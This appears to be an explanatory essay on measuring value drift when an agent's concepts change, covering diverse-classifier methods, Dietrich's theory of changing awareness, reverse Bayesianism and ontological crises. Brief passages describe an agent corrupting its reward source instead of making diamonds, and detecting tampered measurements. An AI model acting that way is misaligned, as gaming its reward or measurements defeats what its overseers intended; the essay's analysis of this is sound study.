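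Another option is to ask a human which candidate is right. According to *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), which describes a method called DivDis, picking the best of N candidates with probability at least 1 − δ takes 2 ln(2N/δ)/Δ² randomly chosen labelled examples, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best candidate and the next. For two candidates and a probability of 95%, that is 36 labels if the wrong candidate errs on half the images and the right one never errs, and 877 if the wrong one errs on only a tenth. Choosing the images well takes far fewer labels. If one of the two candidates is exactly right, a single reliable label on a smiling face marked "sad" is enough to identify it.

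When measuring how far an agent's own preferences have moved, it matters who supplies the labels. If the agent supplies them after its change, they already reflect its new values, so the chosen translation will tend to agree with those values however far they have moved. A human overseer's labels don't have this problem when the agent is an AI, unless the human's concepts have splintered too. Armstrong calls asking a human a "stopgap" for current systems. He thinks getting the right extrapolation onto the list of candidates is harder than choosing it from the list.

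### Tests on images and text

Several machine learning methods try to build such a list by training classifiers that all fit the labelled examples but disagree on new, unlabelled ones. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) presents D-BAT, which spreads the candidates as far apart as possible so that one of them is always close to the unknown right answer. DivDis makes the candidates' predictions statistically independent. For two balanced yes-or-no concepts, independence means a Pearson distance of 0.71 and disagreement on every example means a distance of 1, so each method assumes in advance how far apart the right candidates are.

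Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested what happens when that assumption is wrong. In one dataset, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. During training, zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. D-BAT did best when the two features disagreed on all the unlabelled images, and DivDis when they disagreed on half. At other proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. On standard image datasets, using the second-best choice of network and pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Training more than two candidates brought no meaningful improvement, even though the experimenters always picked the most accurate candidate afterwards, so a longer list was no more likely to contain a good extrapolation.

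Armstrong's group began with image classification because it was the easiest place to start, and by the time of the interview had published a benchmark based on the happy and sad faces. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method, ACE. ACE trains two or more classifiers on the same labels, finds the unlabelled examples on which they already disagree most, and trains them to disagree more confidently on those, while leaving them free to agree elsewhere. The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate, the share of new examples on which the concepts conflict (m in the faces example).

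One test used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the type of bird usually, but not always, matches the background. The methods had labels only for the bird, and the table shows how accurately their classifiers recovered each feature. The last column gives the lowest bird accuracy among the combinations of bird and background.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
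| Standard training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

With the higher bound, ACE found both concepts without being given any information about the background. On six datasets where the features always matched during training, it also did best when the mix rate was at or above 0.5. It did poorly when the true rate was below the bound. For balanced concepts like those of the faces, a lower bound of 0.5 means assuming the two extrapolations are at least 0.71 apart. Daniels and colleagues try to infer the bound by raising it until the classifiers' error on held-out data jumps. The jump was a very strong signal on synthetic images and a moderate one on realistic images, but they chose the cut-off partly by looking at the right answers.

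ACE was also applied to measurement tampering, where a classifier must tell whether an outcome is really good or someone has altered the measurements to make it look good. On a task about a diamond in a vault, ACE came within 1% of the best existing method, which uses information from several separate measurements that ACE does not use.

All these tests involve classifiers, which sort examples into categories, whereas a utility function must also specify how much better one new outcome is than another. Daniels and colleagues also warn that classifiers can learn to differ on unrelated features while still fitting every label. This is like adding an h that is zero on all the old cases and unrelated to what anyone wanted.

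## Dietrich's theory of outcomes that split or appear

Colthurst and Armstrong start from the many value functions that fit an agent's old preferences and look for a way to choose among them. Some economists have asked which old preferences a rational agent must keep when its concepts change. Dietrich's *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (2018) answers this question for both outcomes that split and outcomes that appear.

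The theorem in the title is the basis of a standard theory of choice under uncertainty, which Leonard Savage published in 1954. In Savage's theory, an agent chooses between acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. If the agent's preferences between acts meet certain axioms, it chooses as if it had a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome, and maximised expected utility. Savage kept the states and outcomes fixed, but Dietrich lets both change.

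### Coarse and incomplete awareness

Dietrich describes the agent from the viewpoint of an observer who knows all the objective outcomes and states. Each outcome the agent can conceive of is a group of objective outcomes, and the groups don't overlap. The same goes for states. The agent doesn't have to think of its outcomes as groups. For example, someone can conceive of "having close friends" as one simple thing, unaware of the many forms it might take.

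An expansion of the agent's ontology corrects incomplete awareness. For example, a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island may not have thought of a tsunami at all, so some objective states belong to none of the planner's groups. A refinement corrects awareness that is too coarse, as when the planner has thought of a tsunami but doesn't distinguish between one coming from the east and one coming from the west.

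A context is a situation in which the agent has particular sets of outcomes and states. An outcome is preserved between two contexts if exactly the same group appears in both. Suppose an agent knows of two outcomes, {a, b} and {c}. If it learns to tell a from b, only {c} is preserved. If it instead learns of a new outcome d, both old outcomes are preserved.

The observer has to decide which of these has happened. Take the woman from the first section, who preferred fish to soup until she discovered turmeric. If her old concept of soup covered only soup without turmeric, her awareness was incomplete, and plain fish and plain soup are preserved. If it covered every soup, her awareness was too coarse, both old outcomes have split, and nothing is preserved. Dietrich accepts that an agent's outcomes and states may be an observer's hypothesis about how the agent sees the world. The framework therefore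 assumes a translation between ontologies rather than deriving one.

### Rules for revising utilities and probabilities

Dietrich considers several rules for what stays fixed when awareness changes. An event here is a set of states.

| Rule | What stays fixed |
|---|---|
| R1 | Utilities of preserved outcomes, apart from a positive scale factor and a constant |
| R1+ | Utilities of preserved outcomes, exactly |
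| R2 | Ratios between the probabilities of preserved events |
| R2+ | Probabilities of preserved events, exactly |
| R2++ | The probability of an event, even if the agent now describes it differently |
| R3 | Probabilities of enough chance events, such as coin tosses |

An example about war shows how R2 and R2++ differ. Someone who thinks of war between two countries as a single possibility may find it likely. If they then divide it into an attack by the first country and an attack by the second, they may find each attack unlikely and conclude that war is unlikely too. R2 allows this change because "war" is no longer one of their basic possibilities, but R2++ forbids it because the event is objectively the same.

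The theory has six axioms, which in plain words require the following:

1. In each context, the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
2. Only the states in which two acts have different outcomes affect the choice between them. If the acts differ only when it rains, it doesn't matter whether the agent knows of one kind of dry weather or 17.
3. An agent that prefers one outcome to another still prefers it given any event it considers possible.
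4. Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize, even if its set of outcomes has changed.
5. In every context, the agent prefers some act to some other.
6. The agent could divide its states by chance events such as dice rolls, until each part is too unlikely for a change of outcome there to reverse a strict preference. Its preferences between gambles on such events are the same in every context.

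Dietrich proves that an agent satisfies all six axioms if and only if it maximises expected utility in every context and revises its utilities and probabilities by R1, R2 and R3. The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique apart from their scale and an added constant. With only one context, the result is Savage's theorem.

R1 follows largely from the second axiom. Suppose the agent's outcomes change but its states stay the same. The axiom implies that the agent ranks any two acts that lead only to preserved outcomes the same way before and after the change. Two utility functions that rank all these acts the same way can differ only in scale and by an added constant.

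### Distance on preserved outcomes

The preserved outcomes are a common domain for the old and new preferences, though they may be only a small part of either ontology. If the agent satisfies the axioms, its preferences over these outcomes do not change, so any distance that ignores scale and added constants is zero there. Such an agent cannot change its values if all its outcomes are preserved.

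This is much stricter than the thresholds discussed so far. Dietrich assumes an agent that is ideally rational except that its awareness changes, and doesn't try to describe how people come to want better things. Yudkowsky's Fred could break R1 just by ceasing to hate Steve, without learning any new concepts. A positive distance on preserved outcomes therefore means that something other than growing awareness has changed the agent's preferences, though not necessarily for the worse.

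How much R1 can detect depends on the number of preserved outcomes. Suppose there are three, with A the worst and C the best. R1 then fixes the position of B between them:

(U(B) − U(A)) / (U(C) − U(A))

If k outcomes are preserved and they are not all equally good, R1 fixes k − 2 such numbers. If only two are preserved, R1 fixes just their order, because scaling and shifting can turn any two utilities into any other two in the same order. If one or none is preserved, R1 fixes nothing. In the turmeric example, the woman must still prefer plain fish to plain soup if her awareness was incomplete, but R1 doesn't constrain her preferences if her awareness was too coarse.

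One of Dietrich's examples includes a change of utility that R1 can't be used to assess. The objective outcomes are the numbers from 0 up to 100, which the agent groups into intervals. It gives the lowest interval a utility of 1, the next a utility of 2, and so on. With the intervals [0, 50) and [50, 100), the upper interval has utility 2. If the agent then splits the lower interval into [0, 10) and [10, 50), the utility of [50, 100) rises to 3, although nothing about that interval has changed. R1 allows this because [50, 100) is the only preserved outcome.

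With more intervals, the same way of assigning utilities violates R1. Suppose the agent starts with [0, 10), [10, 50), [50, 90) and [90, 100), with utilities 1, 2, 3 and 4, and splits the second interval in two. The utilities of the three preserved intervals go from 1, 3 and 4 to 1, 4 and 5, so the middle one moves from 2/3 to 3/4 of the way from worst to best. Before the split, the agent would have given up [50, 90) for a 70% chance of [90, 100) and a 30% chance of [0, 10). Afterwards it would refuse. If it had split [10, 50) into ten parts, the middle preserved interval would have moved to 11/12.

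R1 applies to any two contexts, not just successive ones, so it rules out the chain in the section on Yudkowsky where someone loses the concept of A and regains it with its rank against C reversed. Comparing successive contexts would miss the reversal, which appears between the first context and the last.

Even if every pair of contexts passes this test, there may be no single scale for all of them. Consider three contexts with these utilities:

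| Context | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | – |
| 2 | – | – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | – | – | 0 | 1 |

Each pair of contexts shares two outcomes and ranks them in the same order, so every distance on preserved outcomes is zero. In context 1, the gap between A and B is equal to the gap between C and D. In context 2, the gap between C and D is equal to the gap between E and F. But in context 3, the gap between A and B is twice the gap between E and F. No rescaling can make all three agree. Dietrich points out that R1+ can fail in this way, and shows that a common scale does exist if all the contexts share at least two outcomes. (Those two must differ in value to fix the scale.)

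R1 also places no limit on the value of new outcomes. Suppose an agent still values being poor at 0, comfortable at 5 and rich at 10, but discovers a drug that produces bliss, which it values at 1,000. It would now give up a guarantee of being rich for a 2% chance of bliss and a 98% chance of being poor. The distance on preserved outcomes is zero, even though the drug may take over the agent's whole life.

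### When an outcome splits

Two of the rules in the table apply to an outcome that has split only if we assume something about how the agent values coarse outcomes. Dietrich describes a "classical" agent, which values a coarse outcome at the average utility of the objective outcomes in it, weighted by their probabilities. This is Colthurst's averaging constraint with beliefs as the weights. If several outcomes merge into one, the utility of the merged outcome is therefore a weighted average of theirs.

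We can turn this condition into a measure of how far an agent's values have moved. Suppose the agent valued being poor at 0, comfortable at 5 and rich at 10. It then learns to distinguish being rich and lonely, which it values at 4, from being rich with friends, which it values at 12. It still gives 0 to poor and 5 to comfortable, and these two fix the scale. If w is the weight of being rich and lonely, the averaging gap is

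|10 − (4w + 12(1 − w))|

| Weight on rich and lonely | Average of the parts | Averaging gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 2 |
| ¼ | 10 | 0 |
| ½ | 8 | 2 |
| ¾ | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |

With equal weights, the average is 8 and the gap is 2, so the agent seems to care less about being rich than it did before. With weights of ¼ and ¾, the average is 10 and there is no gap. The measure therefore mixes changes in value with changes in belief. Suppose an agent would once have valued the two parts at 6 and 14 and thought them equally likely, so that riches were worth 10. It now values each part 2 lower, at 4 and 12, but it has also become more optimistic about friendship and weights them ¼ and ¾. The gap is zero because the change in its beliefs has cancelled the change in its values.

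Measuring the gap requires a fixed scale. If being poor were the only preserved outcome, we could multiply all the new utilities by 1.25 without changing the preferences they express. The equally weighted average would then rise from 8 to 10, and the gap would disappear.

Part of the gap doesn't depend on beliefs. If the whole were worth 10 and the parts 4 and 8, no weights could bring the parts' average above 8, so the gap would be at least 2. Dietrich uses the term "dynamic dominance violation" for the reverse case, in which two outcomes merge into one worth more than either. Counting only this minimum gap would miss a great deal. An agent that valued the parts at −1,000 and 11 would have a minimum gap of zero, because a weight of about 0.001 on the first part makes the average 10.

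Overlapping concepts can reveal more. Suppose an agent values a at 0, b at 6 and c at 12. In one context it lumps a and b together and values the result at 3, and in another it lumps b and c together and values the result at 9. If the agent is classical, it must treat a, b and c as equally likely, so it should value a and c together at 6. If it values them at 9 instead, no fixed beliefs can explain its values, and the gap from the classical value is 3.

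Usually, though, someone has to supply the weights. Before the change, the agent had no probabilities for being lonely or having friends when rich, because it did not distinguish the two. If it reports these probabilities after the change, they may have changed along with its values. The weights may also depend on what the agent does. Suppose half of lottery winners are lonely, but only a quarter of people who get rich by building a business. Being rich would then be worth 8 after winning a lottery and 10 after building a business, so no single value for "rich" would be right for both.

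Dietrich doubts that real agents are classical, because an agent that can weigh up all the objective outcomes within "rich" should also be able to distinguish them. One possible answer is that the agent could have made these distinctions but left them out for simplicity, and returns to them when it assigns utilities. Dietrich leaves open whether this is psychologically plausible. The paper doesn't derive the averaging condition from axioms, though it suggests that a 1966 theorem by Bolker might help.

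R1+ is compatible with other ways of valuing coarse outcomes, such as by their worst or best part. An agent that values riches by their worst part would value them at 10 if it later valued the two kinds at 10 and 14. The equal-weight average of the two kinds is 12, so the averaging gap is 2 even though the agent's values have not changed.

If both old outcomes split for the woman with the soup, the averaging condition still gives a test. No outcome is preserved to fix the scale, so we can check only whether fish still beats soup on average. With her new values from the first section, fish averages between 0.5 and 0.6. Soup is worth 1 with turmeric and 0 without, so its average is the share of soups that contain turmeric. Her old preference for fish fits her new values if that share is below 50%, and doesn't if it is above 60%.

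### Reverse Bayesianism

Dietrich's rule for probabilities is related to an earlier one in Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013). In their framework, a state specifies the consequence of every available act, so two acts and two possible consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Discovering a third act instead splits each old state in two, which raises the number from four to eight.

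When someone discovers a new consequence, the ratios between the probabilities of the old states stay the same. If three old states have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the new states together get 0.2, the old ones fall to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. This is called "reverse Bayesianism" because adding states lowers the old probabilities in proportion, whereas ruling out a state in ordinary Bayesian updating raises the remaining ones in proportion. The theory does not predict how much probability the new states get.

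Karni and Vierø also assume invariant risk preferences, meaning that a discovery doesn't change how the agent ranks lotteries over consequences it already knew. The new utility function must then agree with the old one on every old consequence, once both are on the same scale. Their agent can discover consequences but never splits them, so all its old consequences are preserved. The distance on this set is therefore always zero, and the agent only has to assign utilities to the consequences it has discovered.

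The agent's choices between acts can still change. Karni and Vierø give the example of syphilis, a consequence of sex that was new to Europeans after the discovery of the New World. Someone who learned of it could have become more cautious about sex without changing their ranking of anything they had known before. As with Fred's boxes, this change would show up only in a distance between rankings of acts.

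The assumption about lotteries turned out to be unnecessary, because another axiom already requires the discovery to leave preferences unchanged between acts that differ only in the old states. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), who generalise the earlier paper in *Reverse Bayesianism*, credit this result to Dominiak and Tserenjigmid. Suppose the agent used to prefer lottery p to lottery q. Take two acts that have the same outcome in every new state, but give p and q respectively in the old ones. The agent must still prefer the first act, and since the acts differ only in giving p or q, it must still prefer p to q. An agent that reverses its ranking of known consequences therefore also violates that axiom.

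Karni and Vierø (2016) later modelled agents that expect to make discoveries and assign a utility to consequences they can't yet describe. This would let us treat a new outcome as part of an old one. An agent might assign a utility of 3 to "something I can't imagine", an outcome that splits when the agent discovers the drug. We could then calculate an averaging gap, but the agent would have to weigh the bliss it now knows about against everything it still can't imagine.

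### When old ratios break

The rules for probabilities affect the distance because the averaging gap uses probabilities as weights. Philosophers have questioned whether growing awareness should preserve the old probability ratios. In Pettigrew's example from the first section, someone starts out thinking Jan is equally likely to be liberal or conservative. If they then learn that there are two kinds of liberal and still spread their probabilities evenly over all the categories, they will think Jan is twice as likely to be liberal as conservative.

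R2 allows this because centrist and conservative, the preserved categories, remain equally likely. R2++ forbids it because the probability that Jan is some kind of liberal has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. Karni and Vierø's rule for old states that split would forbid it too, since it preserves the ratios between the old states' probabilities when each state is replaced by all its parts. The rules differ on whether the total probability of "liberal" should stay the same. Computing an averaging gap also requires an answer to this when "liberal" is one part of a larger outcome.

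In other cases, people may disagree about whether a category is preserved. Suppose someone emails a friend and gets no reply. They think it twice as likely that the friend is annoyed as that the friend is on good terms with them but forgot to reply. They then learn about spam filters and give a 40% probability to the friend being on good terms and never having seen the email. The old possibilities keep their 2:1 ratio, at 40% and 20%. But the probability that the two are on good terms has risen from about 33% to 60%, making it more likely than annoyance. The ratio of annoyance to "on good terms" is therefore preserved only if "on good terms" meant "on good terms but forgot", rather than on good terms whatever the reason for not replying.

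A discovery can also rule out something that seemed possible before. Karni and colleagues describe an injured athlete who thinks a painkiller has a 50% chance of getting him ready to compete within a month. Without it, he is sure he will need more than a month but no more than a year. Then he learns that the drug is highly addictive, that it won't get him ready within a month, and that he may never compete again if he takes it. A quick recovery with the drug was as likely as a slow one and now has zero probability, so Karni and colleagues preserve probability ratios only between states that were possible before and still are. The athlete now has good reason to refuse the drug, but his utilities for competing next month or next year are unchanged, so the distance on known consequences is zero.

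*Unforeseen Evidence* deals with learning a distinction and receiving evidence about it at the same time. A patient gives diseases A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that tests rule out C2. His new probabilities might be 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. A is still twice as likely as B, but it has gone from twice as likely as C to four times as likely.

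The paper explains this by an intermediate step. The patient first divides C's probability between the variants, giving each 1/8, then drops C2 and scales up the rest. He may never hold the intermediate beliefs, so nobody can observe them directly. If the evidence rules out only part of each old possibility, the old ratios can change almost without limit, which *Unforeseen Evidence* calls a paradigm shift.

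The averaging gap should be calculated with those intermediate beliefs. Suppose that when the agent learned to distinguish two kinds of riches, it also learned that it would certainly have friends if it were rich. Its current beliefs put all the weight on the kind worth 12, which is 2 more than its old value of 10. But the agent held that old value before it learned about the friends. If its intermediate weights were ¼ and ¾, the correct gap is zero, and the difference of 2 comes only from learning that it would have friends.

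In *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, Schipper (2022, revised 2025) studies someone who keeps sampling objects, such as species, without knowing which kinds exist. Schipper shows that beliefs that depend only on how many kinds have appeared and how often, not on the order, can violate reverse Bayesianism, although the best-known models of this type satisfy it. In the oldest, from De Morgan, someone who has seen one species twice and another once gives them probabilities of 2/4 and 1/4 for the next draw, leaving 1/4 for a new species. If the next draw is a new species, the two old ones get 2/5 and 1/5, the new one gets 1/5, and 1/5 remains for another new species. The ratio between the old species is still 2:1. The model also determines how much probability a newly discovered species gets, which Karni and Vierø's original theory does not specify.

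An agent can also learn from someone's choice to tell it about a new concept. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) models a buyer that has not thought of all the costs a contractor might have. The contractor can point out further possibilities before the buyer offers terms. If the buyer is unaware only of higher costs, any contractor that has them will mention them, because otherwise the buyer would offer it no acceptable deal. If the buyer is unaware only of lower costs, no contractor will mention them. What the contractor reveals can therefore help the buyer infer its costs, and the buyer may rule out some costs it had considered possible. Francetich and Schipper apply reverse Bayesianism only to the costs that remain.

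## Comparing old and new values through choices and sense data

Dietrich's rules need at least two preserved outcomes, or beliefs about how an old outcome divides. Some changes of ontology provide neither. The usual example is the diamond maximiser, an imaginary AI whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as it can into diamond. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses this goal because the amount of diamond seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But that definition assumes the agent's model of the world contains carbon atoms. LessWrong's *Ontology identification* describes an agent that knows only the physics of about 1900 but runs in our universe, where atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics. Once it learns this, its basic terms may no longer include "carbon atom", let alone "diamond".

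When its concepts change, an agent keeps its sense data and the record of its choices. Either might serve as a common domain for comparing its old and new values.

### Values about sense data

A percept is whatever an agent's sensors deliver at one moment. As de Blanc points out, an agent whose utility depends only on its percepts never has to translate it, because the possible sequences of percepts are the same under every theory of the world. His example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, which maximises the numbers it receives through a reward channel. (The agent in de Blanc's corridor also has fixed sensor symbols, but it values hidden states.)

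The distance between an agent's old and new utility functions is easy to measure if both are defined over percepts. Suppose a lamp in front of the agent stays lit for an hour each time a detector finds a new diamond in a tray, and the agent values hours of light. Its old and new utility functions assign numbers to the same sequences of light and dark, so any distance measure for utility functions over a fixed set will work.

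De Blanc nevertheless finds this approach unsatisfactory, because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. The agent may also manipulate whatever produces the signal. Suppose that under its old physics the agent could get 100 hours of light only by making 100 diamonds. Under its new physics it knows how to light the lamp directly, so it gets 1,000 hours and makes no diamonds. It values light as much as before, so the distance is 0. Hibbard writes in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* that Hutter himself discussed the possibility that an agent would corrupt the source of its rewards.

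People don't value only their own percepts either. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, apparently by Yudkowsky, gives the example of wanting one's friends to be happy. Someone who wants this would not be satisfied by being tricked into believing their friends were happy.

One could instead let the agent value things in the world and work out what each percept is worth to it. If U(s) is the utility of state s and P(s | p) is the probability the agent gives to s after percept p, then the value of the percept is

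W(p) = Σₛ P(s | p) U(s)

The old and new versions of W have the same domain, even if the states behind them don't overlap. But W depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its values. Suppose the agent used to think that an untested hard, clear crystal was a diamond with probability 0.95 and quartz otherwise. It then learns of moissanite, a form of silicon carbide that looks very like diamond, and lowers the probability of diamond to 0.6. The table compares two agents with this history, one that still wants diamonds and one that now wants any hard, clear crystal.

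| Percept | Old value | New value, still wants diamonds | New value, wants any hard, clear crystal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard, clear crystal, untested | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Crystal that has passed a test only diamonds pass | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The largest gap from the old values is 0.35 for the agent that still wants diamonds and 0.05 for the one that doesn't. A threshold of 0.2 would therefore reject the agent whose values stayed the same and accept the one whose values changed. As with Fred's boxes, the distance depends on what the agent believes as well as what it wants.

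Sense data may also not be enough to learn a goal from. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* studies agents whose rewards depend on things they can't observe, and finds that the problem is learnable only under certain assumptions about the reward function. The paper avoids de Blanc's translation problem through its choice of reward functions.

### Values inferred from past choices

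The record of an agent's choices seems closer to its values. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a utility function that would explain someone's behaviour, and an agent could apply it to itself. Suppose a diamond collector who believed in something like ancient Greek science learns quantum physics. It could review its past decisions and infer which utility function, stated in quantum terms, would have led to them. The new function would produce similar behaviour in similar circumstances, and the agent would not need a general map from Greek science to quantum physics.

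The agent would still need to describe its old options in new terms. It can test the stones it collected if it kept them, but if it sold them, it may never know what some of them were.

A simple distance on the record is the share of past choices that the new utility function would reverse. An agent that had come to prefer gravel to diamonds would score 1, so this distance does detect some changes. Suppose, though, that the record consists of 1,000 choices of a clear natural diamond over a piece of gravel. At least three utility functions explain all of them:

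- Carbon lattice: the agent values carbon atoms in the arrangement found in diamond.
- Mostly carbon-12 lattice: it values the same arrangement, but only if most of the atoms are carbon-12, the isotope that makes up about 99% of natural carbon.
- Hard transparent crystal: it values anything hard, clear and crystalline, whatever the atoms.

The agent could not have stated the second of these before it learned nuclear physics. All three give 1 to natural diamond and 0 to gravel, so the distance between any two of them, measured on the record, is 0. The agent then comes across three new items: synthetic diamond made of ordinary carbon, diamond made of carbon-13, and moissanite.

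| Item | Carbon lattice | Mostly carbon-12 lattice | Hard transparent crystal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gravel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carbon-13 diamond | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Moissanite | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first and second functions differ on carbon-13 diamond, the first and third on moissanite, and the second and third on both. The distances on the new items are therefore 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3.

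Functions that fit the whole record can differ only on items outside it, which are the items that new concepts let the agent recognise or make. A distance measured on old choices leaves these items out. Adding them to the record helps little, because even the two functions that are furthest apart would then differ on only 2 of 1,003 choices, a distance of about 0.002.

The disagreement can greatly change what the agent does. Suppose moissanite costs a tenth as much to make as diamond, and the agent can afford 100 diamonds. If it values hard transparent crystals, it will make 1,000 pieces of moissanite and no diamonds. New physics makes such outcomes more likely because it gives the agent far more ways to affect the world than it had when it made the old choices. A visit to a jeweller could cause the same problem on a smaller scale, and Armstrong told AXRP that going somewhere slightly different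 and changing one's ontology lie on a continuum.

A more varied record of choices rules out more candidate functions. If the agent had chosen a black, opaque diamond over gravel, that choice alone would exclude the third function. But no choice among natural stones could distinguish the first two, because carbon in natural diamonds is nearly all carbon-12.

The record also omits how the agent defined its old goal, so inferring values from behaviour alone discards that definition along with the old physics. If the goal was explicitly about carbon atoms, the third function was never a good translation, however well it explains the choices.

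The comparison also depends on how we explain the agent's mistakes. Suppose tests show that five of the 1,000 stones the agent chose were moissanite. The third function explains all 1,000 choices, while the first explains only 995. If we assume that the agent independently makes the wrong choice 1% of the time, the record favours the third function by 99⁵ to 1, or about 9.5 billion to 1. If we assume that the agent could not tell moissanite from diamond, it would have taken those five stones under either function, so the record favours neither.

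To choose between these assumptions, we need to know what the agent believed about the stones, so the comparison again depends on its old ontology. The distance on the record has the same fault as the distance on percepts. It is 0.005 for an agent that has always wanted carbon lattices, because that agent would now refuse the five stones, and 0 for an agent that has switched to wanting hard transparent crystals, because that agent would choose them again.

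### Values whose object does not exist

Diamonds still exist after the discovery of nuclear physics, even if none of the theory's basic terms refers to them. But an agent can also value something that turns out not to exist. A commenter on Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) considers this a far harder problem than learning that something real isn't fundamental. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, calls these "warrantless goals" and gives the example of an agent whose task is to find his sister, though he has none.

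Suppose a man's utility function gives a weight of 0.8 to people's souls flourishing and 0.2 to people being comfortable. He then concludes that there are no souls. After some thought, he adopts new values, giving a weight of 0.7 to flourishing minds and 0.3 to comfort. How far his values have moved depends on what we think happened to the value he placed on souls.

#### Rescuing the value

An Arbital article argues that when X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. Its example is people who value warmth for its own sake and then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because the universe contains no basic property of heat, or they could conclude that warm water is still warm, with its warmth made of moving particles, and go on valuing warmth. The article recommends the second response, which leaves someone who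 preferred warm summers to cold winters with the same preference. If a concept fits reality badly, as the ordinary idea of free will may, we should still map the feeling onto the real world as best we can.

The mind might be the nearest real thing to the soul the man believed in. The table compares his new values with two translations of his old ones. The rescue replaces the soul with the mind, and the other translation drops the soul and rescales what is left.

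| Outcome | New values | Soul translated as mind | Soul dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing mind, comfortable | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flourishing mind, uncomfortable | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Stunted mind, comfortable | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Stunted mind, uncomfortable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest gap is 0.1 if the mind replaces the soul. One would expect a small distance from a rescue, which is meant to keep life after the discovery as close to normal as possible.

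When a concept turns out to refer to nothing, there may be several ways to rescue the values that depended on it. Arbital gives the example of someone who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that caloric was what made warmth good. When the theory fails, they could value whatever most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity, or they could return to their feelings about warmth and attach those to moving particles. Suppose they must rank a warm stone against a cold, charged battery, and their new values favour the stone. If we rescue their old values through their feelings, those values also favour the stone, and the distance between old and new is 0. If we use electricity instead, the old values favour the battery, and the distance is 1.

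Arbital favors going back when a theory rests on a factual mistake, but leaves open how many explicit moral beliefs to keep. One argument for keeping them is that some of the best may have come from mistakes. The belief that God created souls equal seems to have helped turn people against slavery, so someone who discarded everything based on it might also lose the commitment to equal rights.

The article also suggests asking what a person would have valued if they had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told them to be upset about it. This would determine the translation without using the new values, as a threshold requires, but the answer is a guess about an upbringing that never happened.

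#### No translation at all

*Ontological Crisis in Humans* raises the possibility that no method of carrying values over to new concepts will work. Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house and thinks in terms of coins, furniture and pets. A prankster upgrades its model of the world to particle physics. Its utility function accepts only a list of everyday objects, so it returns an error and the robot crashes. Wei Dai suggests that people may be in a similar position, because evolution put their view of the world together haphazardly. They also dislike arbitrary moral rules, and there may be no translation principled enough to satisfy them.

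If so, the distance is undefined, because the man's old function gives no value to any of the four outcomes. One commenter replies that the problem has too many solutions rather than none, since many new goals would make the robot collect coins in its old surroundings. In that case there are many admissible translations, which was Colthurst's worry, and the distance is a range.

Wei Dai thinks people mostly avoid the problem by keeping their everyday ontology and consulting physics only for certain predictions. They can then compare their old and new values over people and objects. He doubts this would work in a future where people have vast numbers of copies or merge into group minds. He also doubts that losing faith in God is a severe case, because the believer's world already contained themselves, other people and matter, all of which remain. On that view, most outcomes are preserved and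 the distance over them is well defined. This fits Pärnpuu's example of a believer who loses her faith in God but still wants to help the poor, now out of common decency. A distance over outcomes would be 0 for that goal, although her reason for it has changed.

#### Letting the value lapse

On a third view, a value lapses if its object turns out not to exist. The argument arose in a dispute over personal identity. Some people care about staying made of the same matter, so they would refuse a teleporter that destroys the original and builds a copy. Yudkowsky's essay *Timeless Identity* argues that there is no such thing as a particular atom, so being the original can't depend on having the original atoms. Wei Dai's *Beware Selective Nihilism* (2012) objects that pain and happiness don't exist in fundamental physics either, so by the same reasoning we would have to stop valuing them.

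Tyrrell McAllister answered in the comments that what matters is whether a concept reduces to physics. Pain may reduce to something physical, but some kinds of physical continuity may not refer to anything, in which case it makes sense to call them morally irrelevant. Wei Dai replied that nobody had shown that physical continuity can't be given another meaning. Yudkowsky said he had kept the value and attached it to continuity of cause or pattern.

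Suppose someone who used to refuse the teleporter now uses it every day. If the old value translates into continuity of pattern, the refusal was a factual mistake and the distance is 0. If it translates into a physical continuity that teleportation breaks, the preference has reversed and the distance is 1. If the old value has lapsed, there is nothing to compare. Past reactions may not settle which of these is right, because they depend on how the case looks. In the same comments, Carl Shulman suggests that viewers accept the teleporter in *Star Trek* because it looks like instant travel. They would react very differently if it slowly burned the traveller to ashes and grew a copy in a vat.

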